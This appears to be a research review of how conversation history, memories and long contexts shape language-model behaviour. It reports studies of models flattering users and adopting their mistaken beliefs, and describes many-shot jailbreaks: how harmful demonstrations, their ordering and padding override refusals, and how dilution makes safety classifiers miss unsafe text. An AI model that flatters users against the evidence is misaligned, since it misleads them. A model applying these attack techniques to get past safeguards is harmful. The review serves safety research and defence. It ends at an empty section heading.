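Even a short history can confuse a model if it contains several preferences. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 756 histories of only about 8,200 tokens, in which users wanted different things in different situations. For example, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods with another. The model had to infer which preference applied to a new request. No model exceeded 50% precision (the share of its inferences that were correct) or 65% recall (the share of the true preference it found). Keeping only the conversations that shared the relevant preference raised combined scores by roughly 20 to 30 points. Most of the confusion must have come from the competing preferences, because the histories are far too short for length to be the main cause.

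Unlike the models on HorizonBench, most of these models did best when a preference had changed. This is probably because CUPID's users revealed the new preference through feedback in later conversations, and the models gave recent conversations more weight. That bias helps when the latest statement of a preference is correct, but on HorizonBench the latest clear statement is sometimes out of date.

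### When agreeing is the wrong answer

All these benchmarks count following the user's preferences as success. That is reasonable for preferences about restaurants and writing styles, but a model that learns about a user may also become more sycophantic.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured this while trying not to count justified agreement as a fault. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that called for correction, qualification or at least some caution. Another model judged whether each reply failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. This judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of a set of 299 replies.

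Without any context, the 14 models agreed inappropriately in 14% of cases when the user seemed open to disagreement and in 34% when the user did not. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the overall rate by 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other person made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile fitting the user who made the claim.

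Sycophancy can also mean telling users that they behaved well. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 students, who each produced about 34,000 tokens of conversation with a chatbot over two weeks. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from an online forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not hint that the person was in the wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversation, or with a profile distilled from it.

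| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full conversation | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from, but this was not true of GPT 5.1. Part of the difference may be due to the instructions, because the prompt with the profile also told the model to personalise its answer. Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political issues. Including the conversation made the explanations match a student's politics more closely only when the model could infer the student's views from it.

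### What a memory leaves out

Many assistants now keep a memory of short notes about the user, which software extracts from past conversations and adds to later prompts. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared such memories with the conversations themselves. In each conversation, a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief to an assistant, and each side sent up to four messages. The model then answered a question on the subject. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the answer that matched the user's mistake.

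On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation. It switched 41.2% of the time when it instead had notes from Mem0, a popular memory system, which averaged 47 tokens. With two other memory systems, MemOS and Zep, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where at most 3.7% of answers switched with a memory system, compared with 1.1% with the whole conversation.

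The main reason seems to be that the extracted notes tend to keep the user's claim but leave out the assistant's objections, which the full conversation includes. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the model receives evidence for only one side. With Mem0, the rate was about the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken moral view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). When the user accepted the criticism and took the claim back, the rate dropped to 6.9%, because the notes recorded the retraction.

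Memories of correct beliefs pushed the model toward correct answers just as strongly. When the user had been right about a moral question and the model initially wrong, these memories changed the model's answer to the correct one in 72% to 87% of cases. Bensal and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism produces both the corrections and the errors.

### Conversation after a profile

If intervening text weakens the effect of a user's preferences, it should also weaken the model's tendency to agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by inserting about 32,000 tokens between the profile and the user's message. The inserted text was either questions and answers about maths, science and coding, or a conversation with the same invented user. The table gives the change in inappropriate agreement compared with no context.

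| Before the user's message | Change |
|---|---|
| Profile alone | +6.97 points |
| Technical text alone | −1.45 |
| Profile, then technical text | +2.42 |
| Profile, then conversation with the same user | +3.53 |

After subtracting the effect of the inserted text, the profile itself added 3.87 points (2.42 plus 1.45) when that text was technical and 1.82 points when it was the conversation with the same user. These gains were about 44% and 74% smaller than when the profile came directly before the message.

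The profile's effect shrank more with the user's own conversation in between, but the models still agreed inappropriately more often than with the technical text, 3.53 points above the starting level compared with 2.42. The profile added less in that case partly because the conversation probably already contained much of the same information. The technical text contained nothing about the user, so the 44% figure is the better estimate of dilution. However, it comes from text of only one length, and the technical text may have had its own effect by putting the model into a more analytical style.

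Unrelated text can also make models more sycophantic. Jain and colleagues also tested unrelated chats, mostly about facts and writing tasks, placed before their requests for advice without any user profile. These chats raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Llama often produced nonsense with these long contexts, though, and the researchers excluded those cases. Long irrelevant text therefore doesn't reliably make a model less sycophantic, even though it weakened the effect of a particular profile in the other study.

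In these experiments, the text in between was also fixed in advance. A real user may keep repeating a claim, bringing it close to the next question each time. *SPINE* (2026) notes that earlier tests of such pressure mostly used a few rebuttals or a prepared script. Its own test runs for up to 25 turns and bases each new challenge on the model's last reply.

### The same remedy for both

A longer context can thus weaken both a preference that a model should follow and a pull towards agreement that it should resist. Both come from a few sentences about the user earlier in the conversation, so "I don't eat meat" and "I was right to shout at my sister" may lose influence in the same way. Whether this loss helps or hurts alignment depends on what the user asks later. No experiment here measured both effects in the same models with the same text in between, so it is unknown whether they fade at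 the same rate.

The usual remedies for forgotten preferences could also make a model more sycophantic. Retrieval, profiles and memories all put what the user said long ago next to the current question. On PrefEval, retrieval was the best method for most models. But in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, putting a profile right before the question produced the most inappropriate agreement. A developer who improves an assistant's memory and tests only whether it recalls that the user is vegetarian could miss an increase in sycophancy.

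*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how models use stored memories about a user. In 200 cases, the memories could lead a model to side with the user on a question that calls for a neutral answer. In another 200, memories from one part of the user's life are irrelevant to a question about another part. In the remaining 100, the model needs its memories to answer well. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97% for the first group and 53% for the second. The researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, so these are not everyday failure rates.

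GPT-5.2 was the best at resisting sycophancy and ignoring irrelevant memories, while Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at using helpful ones. Across all the models, skill at using memories was only weakly related to skill at ignoring them when appropriate, so a high score on a benchmark like PrefEval is weak evidence that a model will tell users when they are wrong.

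## Can many harmful examples override safety training?

If the examples in a prompt work as evidence, enough examples of compliance with harmful requests should eventually outweigh a model's safety training. Anil and colleagues tested this prediction on the leading models of 2023 and confirmed it.

Researchers gave each model an invented conversation in which an assistant repeatedly did things it would normally refuse, and then made a new request. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 still behaved well after 5 demonstrations but consistently misbehaved after 256. Some of the new requests were for help with misuse, such as disinformation. Others were yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, or harmless questions like those the assistant in the invented conversation had answered with insults. Claude 2.0 adopted the bad traits and the insults almost completely. On the misuse requests, the share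 of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

On the trait questions, about 128 demonstrations were also enough for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. A separate part of the team then repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code, using the public benchmark HarmBench. Many-shot prompts had a higher success rate than the other jailbreaks in the benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals.)

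The standard form of the attack requires API access, because chat apps such as ChatGPT don't let users write the assistant's earlier replies.

### The shape of the curve

The probabilities of harmful answers changed smoothly with the number of examples, even though the contrast between 5 and 256 examples suggests a threshold. The NLL of harmful answers followed a power law on all three kinds of test, and on the trait questions this held for all five models.

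The same kind of curve appeared on six harmless benchmarks covering logic, trivia and common sense. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that harmful examples work through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. They also analysed a simplified model of induction heads, the parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next. Two versions of this mechanism produced power laws, but nobody has shown that either causes the effect in a real model. If the mechanism is shared, it will be hard to stop a model from learning bad behaviour from its prompt without making it worse at learning useful tasks.

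Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they generally needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. In the earlier worked example, raising the exponent from 0.25 to 0.3 would cut the number of examples needed from 256 to about 100. Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not lower the exponent. Anil and colleagues therefore expected the problem to get worse as models grew, unless developers found a fix.

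The examples also had to be varied if they did not match the final request. When the request involved deception, demonstrations only about discrimination failed, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as matching ones. Most other categories showed the same pattern. A possible explanation, on the Bayesian account, is that a conversation full of discriminatory answers could come from an assistant that answers only discriminatory requests or from one that answers any harmful request, so it is no evidence for the broader behaviour. A conversation that covers many kinds of harm fits only the second assistant.

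### Mixing harmful and benign examples

Because these prompts contained only harmful requests, it is unclear what the models inferred from them. They may have inferred that the assistant does whatever anyone asks, or that it helps with harmful requests in particular. Dai and Patel separated these possibilities by mixing harmful compliance demonstrations with benign ones, up to 128 in total for their first test. They compared three hypotheses:

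| Hypothesis | What harmful compliance depends on | Effect of adding benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | The number of examples of either kind | The same as adding harmful ones |
| Harmful count | The number of harmful examples | None |
| Joint count | Both numbers, with different weights | An increase or a decrease |

They tested four open models on the 1,404 harmful requests described earlier: Llama 3.1 8B, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 32B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. With no demonstrations, Llama already complied with 33.8% of the requests, Gemma with 22.4%, OLMo with 15.7% and GPT-OSS with 10.3%.

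The first test held the total number of examples fixed and set the harmful share to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If only the total matters, the compliance rate should stay the same across these shares. For Llama, OLMo and Gemma, the compliance rate generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total from 4 to 128. These three models therefore did not learn a general rule that the assistant complies.

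The GPT-OSS results only partly support Dai and Patel's summary that all four models distinguish harmful examples from benign ones. GPT-OSS's compliance rate stayed low throughout, so its results give little evidence about which examples it responds to. The differences between mixtures were significant at some total numbers of examples when the benign examples came from ordinary chats, but at none when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests.

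For the other three models, Dai and Patel found the same trends whether the benign examples were ordinary chats, harmless requests that sound dangerous, or the rewrites, which resemble the harmful requests in wording and length. The models were therefore responding to whether the demonstrated request was harmful, not to its topic or style.

### How much benign examples offset harmful ones

The second test decides between the other two hypotheses. Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of compliance from the two counts:

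ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(*N*ₕ + 1) + β₂ ln(*N*_b + 1)

*P* is the probability that the model complies with a harmful request, *N*ₕ is the number of harmful examples and *N*_b is the number of benign ones. The "+ 1" keeps the logarithm defined when a count is zero. The coefficient of interest, β₂, is positive if benign examples raise harmful compliance, negative if they lower it, and zero if they have no effect, as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts.

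Gemma's β₂ was −0.201. Going from 0 to 31 benign examples changes ln(*N*_b + 1) from 0 to ln 32, which is about 3.47. The log odds therefore fall by 0.201 × 3.47, or about 0.70, which cuts the odds in half. If the model had been complying with 50% of harmful requests, its odds would go from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 2, a compliance rate of about 33%. The last column of the table does the same calculation for each model:

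| Model | β₂ | A 50% compliance rate after adding 31 benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 35% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 53% |

In Gemma and Llama, benign examples clearly offset the harmful ones. Dai and Patel suggest that these models take the benign examples as signs of a helpful and harmless assistant, which strengthens refusal even though the examples are unrelated to safety. OLMo fits the harmful-count hypothesis. The regression used about 42,000 responses and would have detected an effect of benign examples much smaller than Gemma's. GPT-OSS shows an increase in compliance, but it is tiny at the model's low compliance rates, where a rate of 10% would rise to about 11%.

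Under this formula, each additional benign example offsets less than the one before. Halving Gemma's odds takes about 31 benign examples, but halving them again would take nearly 1,000 in total, far more than anyone tested. Dai and Patel chose the logarithmic form before fitting it, so this slowdown is an assumption of the model, and the data may not support it at such lengths. They also report only β₂, not β₁, so we can't calculate how many benign examples would cancel one harmful example.

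Enough benign examples can more than offset the effect of harmful ones in the same prompt. In one test, Llama's compliance rate was 10.5 points lower with 16 harmful and 48 benign examples than with no examples. It was 7 points above that baseline with equal numbers of each, and 17 points above it with 48 harmful and 16 benign.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text. In every model tested, jailbreak success rates rose with both the number of harmful examples and their proportion. The paper interprets benign examples as counter-evidence, as the Bayesian account would.

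Benign examples also make the prompt longer, so length might explain the change. Dai and Patel could have settled this by testing a prompt lengthened with neutral text, but they did not. Still, all the harmful examples stayed next to the final request in this test, so they didn't lose influence by moving further away. The same added text left OLMo unaffected, so length alone did not have an effect this large on every model.

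By contrast, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that context length mattered more than whether the examples were varied or even harmful. However, their main tests also included a malicious instruction.

### The effect of each training stage

The differences between the four models raise the question of what in their training caused them. OLMo is the only one of the four whose developer has released the versions from each stage, so Dai and Patel repeated the second test on those:

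| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | β₂ | A 50% compliance rate after adding 31 benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | +0.092 | 58% |
| After DPO | −0.011 (not significant) | 49% |
| After reinforcement learning (final version) | −0.012 (not significant) | 49% |

After SFT, benign examples made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. This suggests that the model partly treated evidence of being cooperative as evidence of being willing to help with anything. After DPO, benign examples no longer had this effect. Reinforcement learning then lowered the overall compliance rate, and benign examples still did not raise it.

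A preference pair could plausibly teach this distinction better than SFT, because the rejected answer can be one that helps with the wrong thing. But Dai and Patel didn't test this explanation, and they overstate their evidence in the abstract by calling preference optimization "the critical training stage". They studied one model trained through one sequence of stages, and the data changed along with the method. In the body of the paper, they write more cautiously that preference optimization coincides with the change.

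In OLMo, DPO also stopped benign examples from making the model less safe, but it did not cause them to make the model safer. Something else in the training of Llama and Gemma must explain why benign examples made those models safer.

### The order of the examples

In the tests so far, benign examples came first and harmful ones last. Dai and Patel also tried other arrangements of 64 examples, half of them harmful. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last and lowest when they came first or in the middle. Alternating and random orders fell in between. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. For GPT-OSS, compliance differed by no more than one or two points across all the arrangements.

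Putting the harmful examples first or in the middle gave nearly the same results. Benign examples came last in both cases, so the results apparently depended on which kind came last, not on the exact position of the rest. When only a quarter of the examples were harmful, Gemma's compliance rate was 51.1% with those examples last and 22% to 32% with any other arrangement. Its rate with no examples was 22.4%, so 16 harmful examples had almost no effect in the safest arrangement.

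This is a problem for the simplest Bayesian law, in which the order of the examples doesn't affect the final odds. A forecaster who thought the assistant's behaviour might change during the conversation would reasonably give more weight to recent examples, and a model might do the same. But the formula would need an extra term to account for this, and the versions fitted so far don't include one.

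It also means that the β₂ values apply to one arrangement, in which the benign examples were as far from the request as possible. Gemma's result suggests that the same number of benign examples would offset much more if they came last. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) similarly found that a single example of safe behaviour substantially reduced the success of harmful prompts when it came at the end.

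### Copying the format without complying

A model can also copy the form of the example answers without copying their compliance. To measure this, Dai and Patel started every example answer with the same words, either the neutral "Answer:" or a cheerful sentence agreeing to help. They then checked how often the model's own answers began that way, separately for compliant answers and refusals.

Llama often copied the opening and then refused. When half the examples were harmful, 86.9% of its refusals began with "Answer:" and 51.5% began with the sentence agreeing to help. Gemma, by contrast, used the agreeing sentence in 52.1% of the responses where it complied but only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo resembled Llama, though it copied the openings less often. GPT-OSS mostly gave a standard refusal that didn't follow the format.

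In Llama, then, the format of an answer is largely separate from whether the model complies. This is clearest with 16 harmful and 48 benign examples, where Llama copied the neutral opening almost as often as in any other condition but complied with fewer harmful requests than it did with no examples. In Gemma, a refusal seems to replace the whole answer, including any style the examples had established. Dai and Patel looked only at outputs, so their results don't establish the internal cause.

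The result also casts doubt on Arora and colleagues' measure of unsafe behaviour, the probability that a response opens with a compliant phrase. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they tested, about half of the responses that open with such a phrase can evidently be refusals, at least when every example in the prompt opens with it. A rise in this probability as examples are added could therefore partly reflect the model copying their style.

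Counting refusals can mislead too, since useless answers count as compliance. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) warns that a damaged model may produce off-topic text or repeat harmful material from the examples in its prompt. The paper therefore used StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. On 400 HarmBench requests, with 0 to 256 examples, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose sharply between 8 and 32 examples and then levelled off, so the effect on this model is not just an artefact of counting refusals. In Anil and colleagues' tests of Claude 2.0, by contrast, misuse rates were still rising at the longest prompts.

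### Reasoning before answering

The models in Anil and colleagues' experiments answered immediately. Many current models first write out a chain of reasoning, during which they can detect conflicts between the examples and their instructions. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which had no special training against many-shot prompts.

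Most of the tests used arithmetic because the right answers are clear. The prompt included an instruction to ignore a marked block of text, which contained many examples with wrong answers. The answers were always 42 in one version and one more than the correct result in another. More examples made the model more likely to copy the error. But for any fixed number of examples, the rate of copying fell towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning.

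A little more reasoning sometimes increased the error before further reasoning removed it. When the examples gave seven times the correct answer, a model that hardly reasoned couldn't work out the pattern well enough to follow it. With somewhat more reasoning it could, so it made the error more often, and with more reasoning still, the error disappeared. The initial increase resembles, on a small scale, Anil and colleagues' concern about larger models, because the ability to learn from examples includes the ability to learn from bad ones.

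Zaremba and colleagues found that many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time on actual requests for harmful help, which they describe as minor susceptibility. The rate reached 25% on a reworded version of the requests, and more reasoning did not clearly reduce it. They found that many of the reworded requests were ambiguous. It was unclear whether answering them broke any rule, and although reasoning helps a model apply rules consistently, it can't settle cases the rules leave open.

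*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar divide in smaller open models, without using many-shot prompts. As QwQ-32B's reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, its resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model is supposed to process) rose from about 35% to 75%. But longer reasoning barely changed any model's results on openly harmful requests.

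### How far the 2024 result still holds

Many harmful examples can largely override safety training in open models of moderate size. They still considerably raised the compliance rate of Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, from May 2026, also found that both open models and models available through commercial interfaces were susceptible. But GPT-OSS-20B was highly resistant, and Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it specifically against many harmful examples. It is smaller than Gemma and OLMo, so training mattered more than size in this small group.

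There is less evidence about the strongest commercial models, and most of it concerns a few examples rather than hundreds. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) concludes that leading models now resist plain harmful question-and-answer examples, though some other ways of using examples still work. It contrasts this with an earlier result on Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, where ten such examples raised the attack success rate from 1% to 87%.

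Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran 7,826 harmful requests through six fixed templates, one of which relied on a few examples. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers in 46,956 attempts (0.17%), and Claude Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04%). There are no separate figures for the template with examples, but it accounts for a sixth of the attempts, so even if it produced all the harmful answers, its success rate would be about 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

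Models that resist fixed templates can still be vulnerable to other attacks. The strongest automated attack in Franco's study, which adapted to the model's responses, succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. The newer Fable 5.1 had a higher rate, 8.8%. The study did not test Fable 5.1 on the fixed templates and used a different model to attack it, so the comparison is less exact.

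The safety organisation FAR.AI tested robustness more generally in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated what it would cost to find a method that reliably gets a model to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed the test. This is consistent with Franco's finding that Fable 5 sometimes gives harmful answers, because an attack that works on one request in twenty is far from reliable.

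The companies' own reports also show improvement, with exceptions. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

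None of these figures isolates the effect of many examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of adversarial prompts and against attackers that adapt over several turns, but its jailbreak section has no test that varies the number of demonstrations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as more robust than its predecessor "including across longer trajectories". This is encouraging, but it refers to long interactions in general, and a model could resist a persistent user over a long conversation and still be swayed by hundreds of consistent harmful examples.

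The 2024 result therefore no longer describes how the best models respond to a few plain examples, but its findings on very long prompts remain largely untested on them. Anil and colleagues' misuse prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra accepts about 13 times as much input, and no published study seems to have measured a leading 2026 model's compliance as harmful examples fill a window of that size. If the power law still applies to these models, a low compliance rate at ten examples is weak evidence about the rate at several thousand. If developers have reduced the exponent, longer prompts might make little difference. GPT-OSS-20B's nearly flat results up to 128 examples suggest that such a reduction may be possible.

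## Does a long context weaken safety even without harmful examples?

A prompt with hundreds of harmful examples is also very long, and long prompts are now routine. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, may accumulate 100,000 tokens of search results before anyone asks it for something harmful. If length alone weakened refusals, ordinary use would carry some of the risk of a many-shot attack.

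Adding text to a prompt makes it longer, dilutes the part that matters and may put more distance between a rule and the request. Any of these could weaken safety, and some changes to a prompt help to tell them apart:

| Change | Total length | Share taken up by the rule | Distance from rule to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add unrelated text between the rule and the request | rises | falls | rises |
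| Add unrelated text before both | rises | falls | same |
| Fill the prompt with copies of the rule | rises | stays high | stays short for the last copy |
| Move the rule closer to the request | same | same | falls |

The subject of the added text may matter too, so a good experiment also compares different texts of the same length.

### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful tasks, such as fraud or disinformation, and simulated tools to carry them out. It also includes harmless tasks for comparison. The researchers used the most detailed version of each task, which all four models could complete unpadded, and added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding. The table shows results for random tokens placed after the task description.

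| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks, no padding | With the longest padding | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | about 5% | about 40% at 200K | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | about 80% | about 10% or 40% at 200K | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | mostly 10–20% | similar, with a jump near its 128K limit | fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | very high | still very high at 150K | stable to 10K, not tested beyond |

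The paper's abstract reports that Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell to about 10%, but the results section reports that the rate halved, which would put it at about 40%.

Refusal rates are hard to interpret once a model can no longer do the task. Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful tasks at 200,000 tokens, but it also scored zero on harmless ones, so it had probably stopped following requests of any kind. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may also reflect confusion. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them, and at 800,000 tokens the model refused less often than at 200,000 while performing even worse. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed less but is arguably more worrying, because with up to 50,000 tokens of padding it refused slightly less often, remained competent, and completed more of the harmful tasks.

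Padding reduced how fully GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast carried out harmful tasks, but the effect was smaller when the padding came before the task description than after it. Length and dilution were the same in both arrangements, so the likely reason is distance. Padding after the description puts up to 200,000 tokens between the task and the point where the agent starts to act. This is evidence that distance makes the agents less capable, but it doesn't show whether distance makes them less likely to refuse.

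The kind of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction, followed by articles related to the task, then random tokens. It did worst with a list of other tasks and an instruction to ignore them. Random tokens are therefore a harder test than most real documents, though perhaps an easier one than a context full of earlier tasks.

In a small share of cases, the agent also refused only after using at least one tool, when it might already have gathered information or contacted an outside service. Longer padding seemed to make these late refusals relatively more common, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

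### Harmful requests alongside a long document

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, used real web documents instead of padding. Crowd workers found documents on sensitive subjects and wrote an instruction for each that might lead a model to answer unsafely. This produced 1,543 cases, with an average document length of 5,424 words. All 16 models, from 2024 or earlier, gave fewer safe answers when they had the document:

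| Model | Safe with the instruction alone | Safe with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |

The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat. The researchers put the instruction once before the document and once after it, and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, one safe answer was enough. If GPT-4o gave two independent answers that were each safe 73.7% of the time, both would be safe in 54% of cases. The measured rate was 40.4%, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole drop.

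To find out why, Lu and colleagues took 400 cases and replaced the document with an unrelated document or random words of the same length. All four models in this test were least safe with the original document and about equally safe with either replacement. The difference was clear for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but small for the two Llama 3.1 models.

A second test varied length by cutting documents into paragraphs and keeping only those most relevant to the safety issue. GPT-4o's safety rate dropped sharply when the first 500 words were added, then hardly changed as the text grew. Llama's rate kept falling. Together, the tests suggest that GPT-4o responded mostly to the document's topic, while length did more harm to Llama's safety. The second test doesn't fully isolate length, though, because each longer version also contained more material related to the harmful subject.

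More recent models usually refuse an openly harmful request even in a long context. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 such requests as a control, each stated in full within the context. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 72% and then 55%, while every other model stayed at 89% or higher. The judge counted anything short of full compliance as safe, so some of the responses counted as safe may have given partial help.

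Better models, more obvious requests or more lenient scoring may explain why the decline here is much smaller than in *LongSafety*. Training probably matters too. *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs* (2024), a separate project with the same name, found that combining short safety examples with general long-context training was not enough to make a model safe on long inputs, but that training on long safety examples helped.

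### How classifiers lose sight of harmful text

Many companies supplement a model's refusals with a safety classifier, or guardrail, which is a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 classifiers, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, which gave 15 sets of results.

Each test hid a short passage, already labelled safe or unsafe, in neutral text from Wikipedia. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. Between the shortest and longest texts, the share of unsafe passages that the classifiers flagged (unsafe recall) fell by an average of 50.1 percentage points, while the share of safe passages that they labelled safe (safe recall) fell by only 1.3. As the texts got longer, most of the classifiers increasingly labelled everything safe.

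| Classifier | Unsafe recall at 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Dai and Patel used the classifier WildGuard to identify refusals. At the greatest length, about 40% of its outputs weren't valid verdicts, and the researchers counted those as errors.

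To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues built a second set of texts of the same length, replacing the Wikipedia text with copies of the unsafe passage so that all of the content was unsafe.

| Text around the unsafe passage | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Copies of the passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

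With dilution removed, about a third of the loss remained, so the researchers attribute that third to length and the rest to dilution. This estimate is reasonable but does not fully separate the two effects, because the copies change more than dilution. Some copies are always near the end of the text, close to where the classifier outputs its classification, and hundreds of copies give it hundreds of chances to detect the problem.

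Classifiers caught unsafe passages most often at the very beginning or end of a text and least often in the middle. For prompts, the gap in detection rate between the edges and the middle grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. Distance from the verdict alone can't explain the loss, because if it did, passages at the beginning would have been the hardest to catch.

Measurements inside six of the classifiers are consistent with dilution. As neutral text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the attention on the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and the score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for "safe". Neither generally happened when copies of the unsafe passage filled the text instead.

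Chen and colleagues also found that, at 8,000 words and above, hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping the same amount of randomly chosen neutral text instead lowered it to 24.0%, so shortening the input helped only when the unsafe passage remained. Multiplying the attention on that passage by eight in the 5% of heads most focused on it raised recall by 6.4 points. This confirms that attention contributes to the failure, but the gain is small compared with the total loss of recall.

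*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) found dilution in general chat models as well. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were given a numbered list of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. With the number of harmful sentences fixed, adding harmless ones lowered both recall (the share of harmful sentences that were flagged) and precision (the share of flagged sentences that were harmful). The drop in recall is the better evidence, because each added harmless sentence is another chance for a false alarm, which would lower precision even if the models were no worse at spotting harmful sentences.

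The models often estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly accurately but identified the wrong ones. They did best when roughly a quarter of the text was harmful, and found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse. Llama 3 found harmful sentences most easily at the beginning of the text and least easily at the end. The main tests used only 600 to 6,000 tokens, so dilution can begin long before a modern context window is full.

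### Two remedies that need no retraining

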